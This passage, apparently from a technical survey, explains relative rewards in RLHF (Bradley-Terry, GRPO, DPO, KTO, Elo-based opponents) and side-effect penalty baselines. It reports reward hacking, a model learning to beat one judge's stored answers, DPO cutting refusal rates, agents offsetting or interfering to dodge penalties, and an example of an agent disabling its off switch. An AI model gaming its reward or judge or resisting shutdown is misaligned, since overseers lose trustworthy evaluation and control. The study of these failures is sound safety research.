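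A comparison can then be hard because the gap between the answers is small or because annotators give it little attention. Suppose one answer contains a serious but well-hidden error, so that the gap is 4, and annotators give it little attention, with $\beta = 0.05$. The log-odds are 0.2, and annotators choose the better answer 55% of the time. They would also choose it 55% of the time with full attention ($\beta = 1$) and a trivial gap of 0.2. Bradley-Terry assigns both pairs a gap of 0.2. Asking more people gives a more precise estimate of the 55% but doesn't show which explanation is right, so Xing advises being especially suspicious of near-even splits when safety is at stake.

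Habits enter the reward most smoothly when they work like a fixed bonus $b$ for each answer, perhaps for being brief or for having a familiar format. If attention is the same for every pair, the fitted score of an answer with true value $R$ is

$$r = \beta R + b.$$

Suppose a full answer about ibuprofen has a true value of 2, and a brief one that omits the risk to the kidneys has a value of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a bonus of 0.8 for brevity, the full answer scores 1.0 and the brief one 1.3. Annotators then pick the worse answer 57% of the time, and the reward model reproduces their choices perfectly. Checking the model's fit to the comparisons can't reveal the annotators' bias toward brevity, and collecting more comparisons from them would only estimate that bias more precisely. The bias toward an assertive tone that LLM judges showed in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments could enter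 a reward in the same way.

Uneven attention can cause errors even when annotators have no such habits. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The majority chooses the better answer in every pair. But the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks above A. This happens because B beat C easily, whereas annotators comparing A with C had trouble seeing what was wrong with C.

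Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 human votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models would add up to zero, apart from chance. Departures from this rule made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win. It could also come from pooling votes by different people on different prompts. The test can't detect a habit that works as a fixed bonus, because it leaves the sums at zero.

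Information from outside the comparisons can help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but the time taken to choose did. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging a medical answer is much more complicated than judging an angle, and an annotator who misses a hidden error may well choose quickly. Still, annotation platforms usually record these times, so a developer could easily test whether they help.

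### Fitting ratings instead

A developer who has people's ratings of answers can train the reward model by regression, adjusting it to predict those ratings as closely as possible. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added human preferences to a public dataset of rated answers, which allowed a fair comparison between regression and Bradley-Terry. At about 70 billion parameters, the two methods performed similarly. A model that combined them scored 94.1 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, and ranked above more than 140 other models at the time.

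The difference is clearer in smaller models. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues trained 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on the same HelpSteer2 answers, each with both regression and Bradley-Terry. Most did much better with regression. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 88.1 on RewardBench with regression and 72.3 with Bradley-Terry, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.2 and 68.7. Phi-3 Small was an exception, scoring 72.4 with regression and 74.1 with Bradley-Terry.

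Ahrabian and colleagues' scores don't support their claim that the gap is much smaller for stronger models such as Gemma 2 9B. The gap was 15.8 points for Gemma 2 9B and 8.1 for the weaker Gemma 2 2B. It was almost the same for the 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, at 10.4 and 10.3. The similar results at 70 billion parameters are better evidence that the gap shrinks with scale.

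The two methods also differed somewhat in their training and data. The regression models went through their data twice and the Bradley-Terry models once. Each answer had ratings for several qualities, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, while each pair had only a single choice. To combine the qualities into one score, the researchers searched for the weights that best predicted human preferences on a separate set of comparisons. The winning method therefore used ratings for training and comparisons for weighting the qualities.

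RewardBench only checks the order of two answers to the same prompt, so it can't show whether either method produces a useful zero. Regression is more likely to, because its predicted ratings refer to a scale with written descriptions. A clinic could use that scale to set a minimum rating for correctness. It should apply the minimum before combining the ratings for different qualities, since a high rating for coherence could otherwise make up for a false statement. The minimum will be only as reliable as the raters, who use scales differently and have their own habits.

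### Setting a threshold

Sometimes a score has to trigger an action, such as refusing a request or blocking an answer before the user sees it. A cut-off on a Bradley-Terry score alone can't do this reliably, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. A cut-off of 50 would pass two answers if they scored 102 and 101 but block them if they scored 2 and 1, although both pairs of scores fit the comparisons equally well. Checking the model's predicted probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because both pairs give the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning.

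One solution is to label each answer separately as right or wrong. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from such labels to predict the probability that an answer is correct. A developer can then flag any answer whose probability falls below a chosen level. If the developer instead pairs each right answer with a wrong one and trains on the pairs, the result is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which again has no zero. Right-or-wrong labels suit mathematics better than medical advice, where an answer can be partly right. Labels based on the final answer also miss errors in the reasoning.

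Another solution is to let annotators reject every answer on offer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) treats rejection as one more option in the comparison and fixes its reward at zero. Answers above zero are then better than nothing in the annotators' eyes, and answers below zero are worse. Under the standard formula for choices among several options, the probability of rejecting all the answers is

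$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_i e^{R_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$. With two answers at 2 and 1, annotators reject both 9% of the time. With answers at -2 and -3, they reject both 84% of the time. The first answer still beats the second 73% of the time in each case, so the rejections supply exactly what the comparisons lacked.

The formula has a weakness when answers are similar. It predicts that annotators will reject a single answer at -2 about 88% of the time, but a set of ten such answers only 42% of the time. That drop makes sense if each answer offers a separate chance of pleasing someone, but not if all ten repeat the same mistake. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* acknowledges that similar answers would need a more complex model. The threshold also varies with the prompt, because annotators tolerate more imperfection in some contexts than in others. That is reasonable for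 choosing a good reply to a casual question, but for a safety limit, the clinic may want to set the tolerance itself instead of learning it from annotators.

A developer who already has a Bradley-Terry model can also give each prompt its own reference answer, one that experts consider barely acceptable, and block anything that scores lower. Both scores contain the same unknown constant, so it cancels when they are compared. But someone has to write and check a reference answer for every prompt, so this is practical for a fixed set of common questions and not for open conversation.

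With any of these methods, the developer has to choose the cut-off by testing it on new answers that people have judged acceptable or unacceptable. A strict cut-off blocks more harmful answers but also more good ones, and the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The developer should test each important kind of prompt separately, because a cut-off that works on average can fail badly on one kind, such as questions about drug interactions. The test also has to be repeated after further training, because the model may then produce answers unlike any in the original data. The people who judge the test answers need enough time and expertise to find hidden errors, or the cut-off will block only the mistakes that annotators would have noticed anyway.

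## Training a model on relative rewards

A developer with a reward model, or a program that checks answers, still has to use the rewards to update the policy. The most common training methods make further comparisons at this stage. Some compare each reward with those for the model's other answers to the same prompt, while others skip the reward and use the difference between two answers. Both kinds of method can discard an absolute standard, even when the reward contains one.

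### Grading on a curve

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, works like grading on a curve. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation to get the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

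Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As Lambert explains, an older method trained a second large network to predict the usual reward for a prompt. Using the group's mean instead saves a lot of memory.

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.125 and their standard deviation is about 0.043, so the three weaker answers each get an advantage of -0.58 and the best gets +1.73. Four answers with rewards of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 get the same advantages. Training therefore reinforces the best answer in a bad group as strongly as the best answer in a good one.

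There are good reasons to subtract the mean. A reward of 0.2 may be progress on a hard prompt, and without the subtraction, training would reinforce every answer to an easy prompt, including the worst. The subtraction also cancels the unknown constant in a reward fitted to comparisons. And reinforcing the best of a bad group should make the next group a little better, so a model can improve from 0.2 to 0.8 over many rounds. If the model never writes an answer that scores above 0.2, it stops improving, but the advantages look the same as they would if it were still improving.

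Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to defend, because it also removes the size of the gap between rewards. Rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 again give advantages of -0.58 and +1.73. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the best answer's advantage would be 0.6 in this group and 0.075 in the other two. The advantages then reflect the size of the gap but still not the level of the rewards, since the answers with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 get the same advantage.

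When rewards are simply right or wrong, the division also changes which prompts count most. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement on a prompt by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where $p$ is the model's current success rate on that prompt. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at either 1% or 99%. Lambert points out that the extra weight can be useful on hard prompts, where a rare correct answer has a lot to teach. It is much less useful on prompts the model already gets right 99% of the time.

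### When every answer gets the same reward

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The rewards then have no effect on the policy, whether the group contains eight failures or eight successes. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards both kinds of group.

Leaving out these groups shifts the reference point for the others. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time and writes eight answers per group. About 43% of the groups will contain no correct answers. In the remaining groups, the average success rate is 17.6%, so GRPO compares a correct answer with an average above the model's true success rate and gives the answer too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses this bias and proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales it without removing it.

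*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restores an absolute reference by adding an imaginary answer with the highest possible reward to each group. The model never writes this answer, but its reward counts toward the group's mean and standard deviation. With eight wrong answers at 0 and the imaginary one at 1, the mean becomes 0.11 and each wrong answer gets an advantage of -0.35. Eight correct answers still get an advantage of zero, which is reasonable because they already match the maximum.

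The table applies this method to the two groups of four, with a maximum reward of 1.

| Rewards | GRPO, weaker three | GRPO, best | With imaginary answer, weaker three | With imaginary answer, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | -0.58 | +1.73 | -0.57 | -0.28 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | -0.58 | +1.73 | -0.69 | +0.17 |

The best answer in the bad group now becomes less likely, but the best in the good group still becomes more likely. Nan and colleagues used only right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics. A correct answer there earns the maximum reward, so the imaginary answer could shrink the correct answer's advantage but never make it negative.

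They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it with 256 attempts per problem. On AIME 2025, a difficult competition, it solved 10.9% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 10.0% after ordinary GRPO. It solved 60.0% at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 53.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the second gain is two problems. A score summarizing results across all numbers of attempts rose from 28.3 to 31.3 on AIME 2025 and from 81.0 to 86.1 on AMC23, an easier competition. DAPO scored 30.3 on AIME 2025 and 83.4 on AMC23.

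Learning from groups of failures explains only part of this. When Nan and colleagues added their changes one at a time, keeping the all-wrong groups contributed 0.7 of the 3.0 points gained on AIME 2025 and 1.7 of the 5.1 on AMC23. The rest came from the imaginary answer's effect on mixed groups and from tighter limits on how far an update could reduce the probability of wrong answers. A failed group gives the model eight answers to avoid but no correct one to learn from, and penalizing wrong answers too strongly can hurt training. With four imaginary answers, the AIME score was 28.9, barely above ordinary GRPO, and an earlier method that gave every wrong answer a fixed advantage of -1 sometimes made training collapse.

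### When answers affect one another's rewards

Subtracting the group's mean is safe only if an answer can't change the rewards of the others. That condition fails when developers reward variety, as many now do to stop models from giving everyone the same reply. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyze this problem in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each earns the same bonus for differing from the other. The bonus disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean, so two good answers each get an advantage of zero whether they are different or identical.

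In a group of $K$ answers, the share of such a bonus that survives is

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)},$$

which is a third for groups of four, three-sevenths for groups of eight, and always less than half. An answer can also gain by reducing the other answers' rewards, since that lowers the mean. This is an exploitable gap of the kind that comes from changing the reference point.

Gao and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters to answer opinion questions in the same proportions as people in a survey. With two answers per question, GRPO pushed the model towards giving the majority answer every time, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Their alternative rewards each answer for the change it makes to the group's average reward, which cut the error to 0.08. This method still compares, but its baseline is the group without that answer, which the answer can't influence.

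### Staying close to a reference policy

A reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones it learned from. Lambert describes models that trained too hard on a reward and ended up repeating text, switching languages or giving readable mathematical reasoning with very wrong answers. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for straying from a reference policy, most often the model as it was before this stage of training. The aim becomes to maximise

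$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over answers $y$ sampled from $\pi$. If $\pi$ gives an answer 20% of the time and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it 2% of the time, each occurrence of that answer enters the average as $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

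The policy that best balances the reward and the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty thus protects the old model's habits, whether they are good or bad. Suppose the reference policy gives a brief answer about ibuprofen, without the kidney warning, 99 times as often as the full one, and the reward correctly scores the full answer 1 point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of the full answer by 7.4, and the model still gives the brief one about 93% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the brief one less than 1% of the time, but it is also much freer to exploit any mistake in the reward.

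### Learning from the gap between two answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula to do without a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

An answer's implied reward is therefore how much more likely it has become since the reference policy, plus a constant for the prompt. That constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, just as it did for fitted rewards, and leaves the loss

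$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right),$$

where $y_c$ is the answer that annotators chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. Training on this loss widens the gap between the two answers but doesn't fix where either one ends up.

Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen and rejected answers a probability of 10% each. Training could move the chosen answer up to 20% and the rejected one down to 2%, or it could move them to 5% and 0.5%. The loss is identical in both cases because the chosen answer ends up ten times as likely as the rejected one. But in the second case, the total probability of all other answers rises from 80% to 94.5%, and the annotators may never have looked at any of them.

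This happens in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

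Their explanation is that similar answers have similar representations inside the model, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the chosen one. The risk is obvious when both answers are refusals with slightly different wording. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that the lost probability tends to go to other answers that were already likely before DPO began. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), the average likelihood of chosen answers also fell on test data, so the effect isn't confined to the training examples.

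A fall in both probabilities can be harmless. The lost probability may go to an answer that means the same thing, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". Lambert says the practical effect is not well known, and many good models have used DPO. But the refusal experiment shows that a developer can't rely on the loss alone to detect a problem.

Several remedies add a more absolute target. One adds a term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer likely, whatever happens to the rejected one. Another, Cal-DPO, sets a target for each log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, $+1/(2\beta)$ for the chosen answer and $-1/(2\beta)$ for the rejected one, and penalises the squared distance from each target. With $\beta = 0.5$, the extra penalty is 0.47 for the example that ends at 20% and 2%, and 6.85 for the one that ends at 5% and 0.5%. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex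 f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of distance.

Changing the data may work better. Razin and colleagues removed the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations. This preserved refusals better than adding a term to the training objective to keep the chosen answers likely.

### Training on single labels

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no pairs at all. Each training example is one answer with a label of good or bad. The name refers to two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO computes such a point, $z$, by estimating how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference policy. Apart from weights for the two kinds of label, the value that training tries to increase is

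$$\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z)\big) \text{ for a good answer, and } \sigma\big(\beta(z - \rho)\big) \text{ for a bad one},$$

where $\rho = \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$.

If a good answer becomes less likely, $\rho$ falls and so does the answer's value, even if a bad answer has become rarer still. KTO therefore directly rewards keeping good answers likely, which DPO does not. But KTO is only partly absolute. The label doesn't depend on another answer, but $z$ moves during training and $\rho$ depends on the reference policy. The labels also don't show which of two good answers is better, and the people giving them have to agree on where "good" begins.

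Such methods avoid DPO's blind spot, but in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) found that they did worse than pairwise methods. The study compared eight methods, though not KTO, on the same data and tuned each one carefully. Four were pairwise, like DPO, with a loss that depends on the gap between two answers. The other four, including Cal-DPO, were pointwise, meaning that all or part of the loss pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down separately.

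With Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, and the pointwise methods won 13.5% to 17.3%. If the distinction made no difference, the pairwise methods would take the top four places only once in 70 times. They also took the top four places with Mistral 7B. Measuring answers against a reference policy, rather than using another formula, made no consistent difference. But on a simple summarisation task, almost all the methods won more than 90% of comparisons, and results for a smaller model on the harder data were mixed.

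Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods use some of the model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together. Pairwise methods ignore such shifts, which leaves more capacity for ranking difficult pairs correctly. If they are right, relative training is efficient at ranking because it ignores these shifts, which is also a weakness when it serves as a safety standard.

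The main tests were also comparisons, and Bansal and colleagues had found that training and testing with the same kind of judgement can exaggerate an improvement. But the pairwise methods also matched or beat the pointwise ones on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the testing method probably doesn't explain the whole result. None of these tests measured how often the models gave a dangerous answer.

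### Moving the reference policy

In long training runs, the penalty for diverging from the original model can become so large that it stops further improvement. To avoid this, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) also updates the reference policy, in DPO, either by copying the model at set intervals or by continually moving the reference policy's parameters part of the way towards the model's.

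Each replacement lets the model move further from where it started. If every round reaches the best policy for the same reward, then after $i$ rounds

$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \, e^{i\,r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Ten rounds with a penalty of $\beta$ therefore lead to the same place as one round with a penalty of $\beta/10$.

Replacing the reference policy each round can still give different results from keeping the original and reducing the penalty to $\beta/i$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two and found that the reduced penalty beat a fixed one, but replacing the reference policy did better still. The paper's explanation is that each new reference policy keeps the model near the region where the reward model was found to be accurate in the previous round.

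That helps only if the previous round produced a good model. In the earlier example of annotators who favour brevity, the fitted reward was 1.3 for the brief ibuprofen answer and 1.0 for the full one. If both answers start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.5$, the model chooses the brief answer 65% of the time after one round and 99.8% of the time after ten rounds with a new reference policy each time. Yet no single round looks like a large departure from its reference policy. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same danger in repeated rounds of DPO, where errors from noisy preferences enter the next reference policy and can grow.

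### Training against changing opponents

Developers can also change the opponent during training. In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B against a pool of Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, the 7B model wrote a group of answers, and an LLM judge compared each one with a stored answer from one opponent. A win earned a reward of 1 and a loss earned 0, and GRPO turned these rewards into advantages.

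The method chooses opponents by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses. The chance of meeting opponent $M$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|R(\pi) - R(M)|}{T}\right),$$

where $R$ is the rating and $T$ controls how strongly the method favours close matches. The model in training began at 1350 and its opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000. With $T = 200$, it initially met the weakest opponent about 79% of the time and the strongest about 4%. As its own rating rose, it met stronger opponents more often.

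The table shows the results after 500 training steps. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed GPT-4 model, with and without an adjustment for length. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.4% | 33.6% | 7.84 |
| Scores from a reward model | 49.0% | 37.4% | 7.79 |
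| Fixed opponent, Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 35.8% | 7.99 |
| Fixed opponent, Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2% | 35.6% | 7.89 |
| Fixed opponent, Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 34.3% | 7.86 |
| Elo-Evolve | 51.2% | 38.0% | 7.82 |

The results table doesn't support the clear hierarchy that Zhao, Zhen and colleagues describe, which puts reward-model scores at the bottom, fixed opponents in the middle and Elo-Evolve at the top. Training on reward-model scores beat training against each of the three fixed opponents once the win rate was adjusted for length, and Elo-Evolve had the second-lowest MT-Bench score. The adjustment also reduces Elo-Evolve's gain over the starting model from 17.8 points to 4.4. The "absolute" scores in this experiment came from a Bradley-Terry model, so the experiment compared two kinds of relative reward.

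The claim that comparisons reduce noise 4.5-fold comes from a separate test. Experts scored 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, and Qwen3-14B, the judge model from training, rated the same pieces individually and compared them in pairs. For pairs whose expert scores differed by 1 point, the researchers estimated the noise at 35.65 in rankings based on its individual ratings and 7.85 in its comparisons.

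The ratio is so large mainly because the ratings barely tracked the experts' scores. They rose by only 0.028 points for each point on the experts' scale, and dividing by such a small number makes the noise estimate large. If they had risen by 0.056 points with the same scatter, the ratio would have been about 2.3. The comparisons were also poor, agreeing with the experts 55% of the time when the scores differed by 1 point, 64% at 2 points, 64% at 3 and 56% at 4.

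A judge with constant noise of 7.85 should have reached about 70% at a gap of 4 points. Only 53 pairs had a gap that large, so chance may explain part of the shortfall. Still, the test gives little reason to think this judge could reliably tell excellent writing from terrible writing. It does suggest that comparisons were the better of two poor signals for this judge and this kind of writing.

### When a moving opponent helps

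A well-matched opponent is useful because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward. Suppose a model writes eight answers. If each has a 5% chance of beating the opponent, there is a 66% chance that all eight lose. If each has a 50% chance, there is less than a 1% chance that all eight get the same result. Choosing opponents of similar strength therefore preserves the training signal as the model improves.

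Close matching may matter less than this suggests. After 300 steps, the model that Zhao, Zhen and colleagues trained against the much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.5%, compared with 35.0% for Elo-Evolve, although Elo-Evolve was ahead by step 500. The length rule may have contributed to this result. An answer earned no reward if it was more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, so the model could write longer answers when its opponent did.

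Updating the opponent during training also maintains the incentive to exploit the judge. If a judge favours an assertive tone, a model can gain from sounding more assertive than a fixed opponent only until it wins nearly every time. A stronger or more assertive opponent restores the incentive. The risk is greatest when the opponent is a recent copy of the model, because both can become more assertive while the win rate stays near 50%.

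Elo-Evolve's opponents were separate models with stored answers, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it. With $T = 20$, the method focused on one opponent at a time and eventually trained only against Qwen3-8B. The model reached its highest Elo rating, 2400, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 50.8% to 43.6% by step 900. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues attribute this drop to a decline in Qwen3-8B, but its stored answers couldn't have become worse. The model more likely learned to beat those particular answers under that particular judge.

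The Elo rating did not show the fall, because it came from the same judge and opponents as the training rewards. A developer whose opponents change during training therefore needs a fixed test, with a different judge and some answers that experts have scored against a written standard. If the rating keeps rising while scores on the fixed test fall, training has gone on too long.

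## Choosing the baseline for a side-effect penalty

A reward usually covers only what the developer asked for, but an agent can also change things that nobody thought to score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer. The developer could subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every accident in advance.

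A more general solution is to penalise the agent for any change to the world and rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty for changes the task needs. This requires a side-effect baseline, the state of the world against which the designer measures the agent's effects.

### Reward minus a penalty

The founding work on this choice is by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which they revised in 2019. At each step, their agent receives

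$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The next state is $s_{t+1}$, and the baseline state at the same moment is $s'_{t+1}$. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between these two states, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

The penalty's weight must be high enough to deter unnecessary damage but low enough to allow damage the task requires. Suppose a shortcut through a vase saves the agent 1 point, while making an omelette earns 50 points and requires breaking eggs. If breaking the vase counts as a deviation of 0.5, and breaking the eggs counts as the same amount in total, any weight between 2 and 100 makes the agent go around the vase and still cook the omelette. If the shortcut saved 60 points, no weight could do both.

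### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. Two use the noop, the action of doing nothing for one step. Suppose a robot starts work at noon in a room with a burning candle. It moves a chair at 12:05 and picks up a cup at 12:10. The table shows what each baseline contains at 12:10.

| Baseline | Baseline state at time $t$ | Candle | Chair | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $s_0$: the state in which the agent began | As at noon | Old place | On the table |
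| Inaction | $s_t^{(0)}$: the state if the agent had taken only noops since the start | Burnt down | Old place | On the table |
| Stepwise inaction | $s_t^{(t-1)}$: the state if the agent had taken a noop in place of its last action only | Burnt down | New place | On the table |

The starting-state baseline therefore counts all three changes against the robot, including the candle, which it never touched. The inaction baseline counts the chair and the cup, and the stepwise baseline counts only the cup.

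Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a slightly different version of inaction, the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined sending the start signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. An AI that is off isn't quite the same as one that takes noops, because people may react to the presence of an AI that is on. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge a complication with the off version, which is that the designers would probably try again if the AI failed to start.

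### Interference and offsetting

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned that an agent penalised for any distance from the starting state would resist all change, including natural change and the actions of others. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test of this, called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it touches the dish. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. The agent can avoid the resulting penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

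The inaction baseline removes that incentive, because the person also eats the sushi in the world where the agent does nothing. But it creates a different bad incentive when the task is to prevent something. In the Vase test, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the penalty applies for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent's best plan is therefore to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back to be broken, which is called offsetting.

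Suppose the agent earns 50 points for rescuing the vase and loses 1 point for each step the world deviates from the baseline, in an episode of 20 steps. An agent that rescues the vase at once and then leaves it alone finishes with 30 points. An agent that rescues it and then puts it back, restoring the baseline after four steps, finishes with 46. A smaller penalty narrows the gap but can't reverse it, because the agent gets no further reward for keeping the vase intact. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had described the same danger more generally, as an agent restoring the default outcome after reaching its goal.

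Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency* to prevent this. The agent incurs a penalty for rescuing the vase only once, in the step when it earns the reward. From then on, the baseline also contains a rescued vase, so leaving it alone incurs no penalty, and putting it back would count as a new change. The agent also has no incentive to stop the person from eating, because the person would have eaten if the agent had done nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) still chooses this baseline because the resulting penalty applies to each action only once and never to inaction.

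The drawback of the stepwise baseline is that the agent can move its own reference point, since every action it takes becomes part of the next baseline. It cannot alter the starting state or the world in which it never acted. Noops can also be dangerous. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash.

### Catching delayed effects

Comparing only one step ahead misses delayed damage. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt. The vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the stepwise baseline also has the vase at the end of the belt, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

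The remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing from a given state on. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state. When the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first rollout but not in the second, so the penalty applies immediately. Krakovna and colleagues average each rollout over all future steps, giving the state $k$ steps ahead a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single future step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens later.

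Turner and colleagues show how much a rollout can change the penalty, using an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Suppose the penalty depends on how long the agent could stay on, discounted at $\gamma = 0.996$. This discounted time is 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it takes one noop first, because it can still disable the switch at the next step. The one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1. A rollout of continued noops leads to shutdown, so the penalty is about 250.

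Rollouts work less well when an action makes sense only as part of a series. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps can't prepare for its landing if the rollout allows it no further actions. They suggest letting the agent follow its actual policy in the rollout instead.

### Measuring the deviation

The baseline only says which two states to compare. Krakovna and colleagues test three ways of measuring the difference, all based on what the agent could still do. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

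$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With a discount $\gamma_r$ of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. Without discounting ($\gamma_r = 1$), only the chance of ever getting there counts.

Unreachability asks how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state:

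$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t).$$

Relative reachability considers all $n$ possible states, written $z_1$ to $z_n$, and averages how much harder each one has become to reach than it would be from the baseline:

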